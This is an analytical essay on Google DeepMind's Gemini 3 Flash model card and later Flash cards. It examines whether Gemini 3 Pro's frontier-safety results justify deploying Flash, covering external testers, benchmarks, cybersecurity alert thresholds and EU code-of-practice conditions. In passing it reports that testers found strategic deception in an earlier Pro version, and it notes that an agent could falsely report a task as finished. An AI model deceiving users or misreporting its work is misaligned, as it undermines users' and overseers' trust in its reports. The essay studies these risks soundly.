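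Google DeepMind judges that the cybersecurity mitigations substantially reduce the risk. Internal and external red teams try to get around the safeguards with jailbreaks, but Google DeepMind publishes no success rates. Mowshowitz criticised this omission and the word "may", which makes it unclear which of the safeguards Google uses.

### The outside testers

Google DeepMind refers to the outside testers only as "third party evaluator(s)", so a reader can't tell how many there were. In the launch announcement, though, Hassabis and colleagues listed the companies Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode as independent assessors, and wrote that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had received early access. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) named the same three companies in December. Neither source links a tester to a particular result. Apollo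 probably ran the deception tests, since it does similar work for OpenAI, but Google DeepMind hasn't confirmed this.

Google had faced similar complaints about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) quotes a letter in which the lawmakers criticised that model's card for lacking "any substantive detail about external evaluations". They also objected that Google wouldn't confirm whether the UK institute had taken part. A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company stood by its testing and reporting, and that the institute and other outside testers checked its models, including Gemini 2.5.

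Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a non-profit's comparison of nine AI companies, gives more detail about the external testing of the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode tested that model too. The longest continuous access any tester had was two to three weeks, down from three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The testers could use 3.1 Pro without the safety filters relevant to their domain. Google DeepMind paid them and stated that the payments did not depend on their conclusions. It also wrote, and had the final say over, the published summaries of their findings.

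If the terms were the same for Gemini 3 Pro, the testers chose their own methods but Google DeepMind decided which results to make public. That control would make the deception finding more credible, since a company has little reason to exaggerate bad news about its own model. It would also make the repeated statement that external results were "consistent" with internal ones less informative. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of independent experts reviewing Google DeepMind's own dangerous-capability tests, though the same was true of the other eight companies.

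## Whether the Gemini 3 Pro results can stand for Gemini 3 Flash

Google DeepMind's severe-risk argument for Gemini 3 Flash fits into one paragraph of the card:

1. Gemini 3 Pro reached no CCL.
2. Flash is "less capable than Gemini 3 Pro".
3. Flash is therefore unlikely to reach a CCL.
4. Under the framework, that makes Flash acceptable to deploy.

Google DeepMind may have run severe-risk tests on Gemini 3 Flash itself, but the card reports none. Testing a Flash model was practical, since Google DeepMind had already tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on its older set of cybersecurity challenges.

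The argument works if Flash is weaker than Pro at every capability that matters for a CCL. Being weaker on average isn't enough, because Flash could still be better at one of those capabilities, such as hacking.

### How much less capable Flash is

Google DeepMind doesn't explain which abilities it compared. Google published some of Flash's benchmark scores at launch, and Hassabis and colleagues had published Pro's a month earlier. Two outside sites list scores for both models: *Gemini 3 Flash*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, and *Model Comparison*, from LLM Stats.

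| Benchmark | What it tests | Flash | Pro | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 33.7% | 37.5% | Google |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 90.4% | 91.9% | Google |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Operating a computer through typed commands | 47.6% | 54.2% | LLM Stats |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 78% | 76.2% | Google |
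| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 34% | 31% | Epoch AI |
| OTIS Mock AIME | Competition mathematics | 96% | 91% | Epoch AI |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Many benchmarks merged into one scale | 152 | 153 | Epoch AI |

Epoch AI's SWE-bench Verified scores are lower than Google's for both models, but Flash still leads by about two points, 75% to 73%. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI found a larger lead for Pro than Google did, with Pro at 93% and Flash at 89%.

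So Flash is "less capable" than Pro in scientific knowledge and terminal work, but "about as capable" would be closer overall. Google went further in its launch announcement, crediting Flash with "Pro-grade reasoning" and calling it "our most impressive model for agentic workflows". Launch posts exaggerate, but it is awkward for Google to praise Flash's agentic work while relying elsewhere on the model being less capable than Pro.

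Only some of these benchmarks are relevant to the framework's risk domains. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond are relevant to CBRN, and Pro leads on both, which supports the card's use of Pro's results for Flash. The closest benchmarks to cybersecurity and machine-learning research are Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. Pro leads on one and Flash on the other, and neither benchmark involves attacking anything. None of the benchmarks measures manipulation, and the puzzles and competition mathematics have no obvious link to any domain.

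Flash outscores Pro by five points or less on the benchmarks where it leads. A lead that small would probably not put Flash over a critical capability level (CCL) that Pro was well short of, but Pro was closer to some CCLs than to others.

### Why cybersecurity is the weak point

In the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, Google DeepMind describes its strategy as a "safety buffer". If a model stays below the alert threshold for a CCL, Google DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular tests won't reach that CCL. This is a good argument for applying Gemini 3 Pro's results to Flash in CBRN, harmful manipulation and machine-learning research. Gemini 3 Pro was below those alert thresholds, and Flash came out a month later with roughly the same abilities. Even if Flash were slightly better in one of these domains, it would probably still be below the CCL.

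Pro had met the alert threshold for cybersecurity, so there was no buffer left in that domain. The case for Flash there depends entirely on Flash being no better than Pro at cyberattacks, and the public evidence on that is mixed. The Flash card doesn't mention that Pro had met the threshold.

### Whether a cheaper model can be more dangerous

Kilpatrick said Flash costs less than a quarter as much as Pro, and an attacker who can keep trying may find a cheaper model more useful than a more capable one.

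Suppose, using invented success rates, that Pro succeeds in 2% of its attempts at some step of an attack. In 75 independent attempts, the number it had at each of Google DeepMind's older challenges, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^75, or 78%. Now suppose Flash succeeds half as often and costs a quarter as much per attempt. The same money buys 300 attempts, and the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95%. Flash's success rate would have to fall to about 0.5%, a quarter of Pro's, for the two models to have the same chance of at least one success.

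The example assumes that both models use the same number of tokens per attempt, that failures are independent, and that failing has no other downside. Real failures often have a common cause, and a failed attempt on a live target can alert its defenders.

Another reply is that tokens are probably a small part of the cost of a major attack. If an attack costs $200,000 and $4,000 of that is for Pro's tokens (invented figures again), switching to Flash saves $3,000. A further reply is that Pro completed none of the simulated full attacks, and more attempts don't help if a model's success rate is zero. But that doesn't address whether a model could help an attacker with single steps, where Pro did well.

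Google DeepMind accepts that cost matters. In the 3.1 Pro card, it reports that Deep Think mode did "considerably worse" on cybersecurity than the ordinary mode once it accounted for the cost of running the model. By the same reasoning, a low price should make a model more worrying. Google DeepMind's CCL for automating AI research also requires a model to replace a team at similar cost. Pro was far enough below that CCL's alert threshold that a lower price probably makes no difference, but the Flash card has no such calculation for any domain.

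### Tendencies don't follow from capability

The misuse CCLs concern what a model enables people to do, so an argument from capability is at least the right kind of argument for them, but it can't establish what a model tends to do. Whatever Google did to turn Pro into a faster, cheaper model may have made it more or less inclined to mislead users, and a lower score on a science exam doesn't show which.

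Flash may share the tendency toward strategic deception that outside testers found in an earlier version of Pro, but the card contains no evidence either way.

A less capable model with a deceptive tendency would presumably be less likely to cause severe harm. But an agent doesn't need much skill to report that it has finished a task when it hasn't, and Flash became the default model in the free Gemini app at launch.

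The card's content-safety scores do measure Flash's behaviour directly, but they cover policy violations and refusals, not honesty. Outside benchmarking at launch didn't make up for this. The ten tests in the main index of Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, cover abilities such as science, coding, mathematics, following instructions and using tools.

### What Google DeepMind's framework requires

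Version 3.0 of the framework commits Google DeepMind to a risk assessment for the first external deployment of a new frontier model. The company reassesses later versions of the same model only if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The framework defines neither "frontier model" nor the point at which a version becomes a new model.

Flash could be considered a separate model or a variant of Pro. It has its own name, price and model card, Google advertised it as "frontier intelligence", and Epoch AI ranked it fourth of the 152 models it was tracking at the time. But Flash is based on Pro and belongs to the same series.

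If Flash is a later version of Pro, Google DeepMind had little new assessment to do, because Flash's gains over Pro are small. If Flash is a new frontier model, Google DeepMind had to assess it, but the framework lets the company skip steps "where a previous risk assessment is still appropriate", and that exception could cover nearly all of the work. Either way, it seems hard to argue that relying on Pro's results broke the framework.

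The card cites the framework's risk acceptance criteria, not either of these provisions. Those criteria don't cover misalignment, so the card's verdict of "acceptable" in that domain isn't based on any rule.

The framework's main gap is that it doesn't explain how to decide whether an earlier assessment is still appropriate. One model's results could therefore stand for another's based on anything from a full set of comparison tests to a single sentence of justification.

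### The European Union's conditions

The EU has a much more detailed rule for this situation. Its code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the most advanced models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, explains the rule using Anthropic's model family. The speaker imagines a developer that can show that Opus, the largest model, is safe and that applies similar mitigations to the smaller Sonnet. Google relies on Pro in much the same way.

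Under the code, a developer needs a "safe reference model". For a model as recent as Gemini 3 Pro, this means that the developer has completed a full risk assessment and that the EU's AI Office has received a report on it. The developer can then treat another model as "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a particular risk on three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause that harm.
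- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, beyond a negligible margin of error. The benchmarks must cover both general capabilities and those specific to the risk. The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safety mitigations that could materially raise the risk.

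The developer must also leave a safety margin for things like measurement error. If the reference model no longer qualifies as one, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessment steps it skipped.

The public evidence falls well short of showing that Gemini 3 Pro's results can stand for Gemini 3 Flash. Flash's higher scores on SWE-bench Verified and ARC-AGI-2 might count as minor increases, but Google DeepMind has published no risk-specific scores for Flash to compare with Pro's. The Flash card does not compare the two models' propensities. For mitigations, it only refers the reader to the Pro card, so it is unclear whether Flash has the same precautionary safeguards against CBRN misuse and cyberattacks.

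None of this shows that Google DeepMind failed to meet the conditions, because the AI Office may have seen a good argument that the public hasn't. Developers send their justification to the office but don't have to publish it. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, they don't have to publish a summary either if the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. The code also waives independent external testing for such models.

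### What Google DeepMind did for later Flash models

| Model and date of card | Basis for the severe-risk conclusion | Severe-risk tests of the model itself in the card |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Dec 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | None |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cybersecurity |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cybersecurity |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Aug 2026 | Its own assessment | All domains |
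| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sept 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | None |

Google DeepMind fully evaluated Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the May and July cards rely on, in February 2026. It found the model better than Gemini 3 Pro at cybersecurity and at the machine-learning tasks in RE-Bench, where the average score rose from 1.04 to 1.27 times the human reference. The model still reached no CCL. Its model card gives these results in a short table. Mowshowitz was glad that Google DeepMind had run the tests and summarised them, but he thought such a brief account was unacceptable for a frontier model.

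For Gemini 3.5 Flash, Google DeepMind replaced the phrase "less capable" with the claim that the model had no meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance "with respect to Frontier Safety". This claim is better because it is about the risk domains rather than general ability. Google DeepMind also needed a new claim because 3.5 Flash beat 3.1 Pro on every coding and agentic benchmark for which the card lists both.

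The new wording is harder to accept for Gemini 3.6 Flash. In that model's card, Google DeepMind reports 63.9% on MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, against 42.6% for 3.1 Pro. A gain of 21 points in one of the framework's own domains looks like a material increase. Google DeepMind could reply that 3.1 Pro had been below the alert threshold in that domain, so the buffer still applied, or that MLE-Bench scores are weak evidence of whether a model can replace a research team, but it makes neither argument in the card.

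Both cards report extra cybersecurity tests, but without scores. Google DeepMind says it ran them because earlier models in the Gemini 3 series had met the alert threshold. That was already true when Gemini 3 Flash came out. By the standard Google DeepMind adopted five months later, Gemini 3 Flash should have had its own cybersecurity tests, and its card should have reported them.

Gemini 3.7 Flash then had a full assessment. Google DeepMind found that it met the alert thresholds for both cybersecurity and CBRN but reached no CCL. In the CBRN tests, some experts got accurate and usable information for every stage of both scenarios. Google DeepMind placed the model below the CCL because average scores were modest and the experts had to steer it towards certain details.

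Gemini 3.1 Pro had been below the CBRN alert threshold, and a month earlier Google DeepMind had cleared 3.6 Flash based on that result. 3.7 Flash may really have been more capable than 3.6 Flash, or 3.6 Flash might also have met the threshold if someone had run the full tests on it. The framework had also changed in April, so the two assessments may not have used the same standard. Still, the 3.7 Flash result raises doubts about clearing Flash models by reference to Pro ones.

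For Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google DeepMind went back to relying on results from an earlier model, 3.7 Flash, and the card mentions no added tests. Since 3.7 Flash had met two alert thresholds, extra testing would be needed in at least one domain under the reasoning in the May and July cards. The argument is also weaker in form than the one for Gemini 3 Flash, because Google DeepMind presents 3.8 Flash as an improvement on 3.7 Flash.

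These later results support the December 2025 verdict on Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is based on it, did better on every benchmark in the May card, yet was still below the cybersecurity CCL in direct tests. Gemini 3.7 Flash, two models further on, was below all the CCLs. It would be very surprising if Gemini 3 Flash had reached one. This evidence is better than the card's own argument because it comes from tests of Flash models, but it didn't exist when Google released Gemini 3 Flash. It also covers only capability. Each new model went through further training, so even a thorough honesty test of 3.7 Flash would reveal little about how honest Gemini 3 Flash was.
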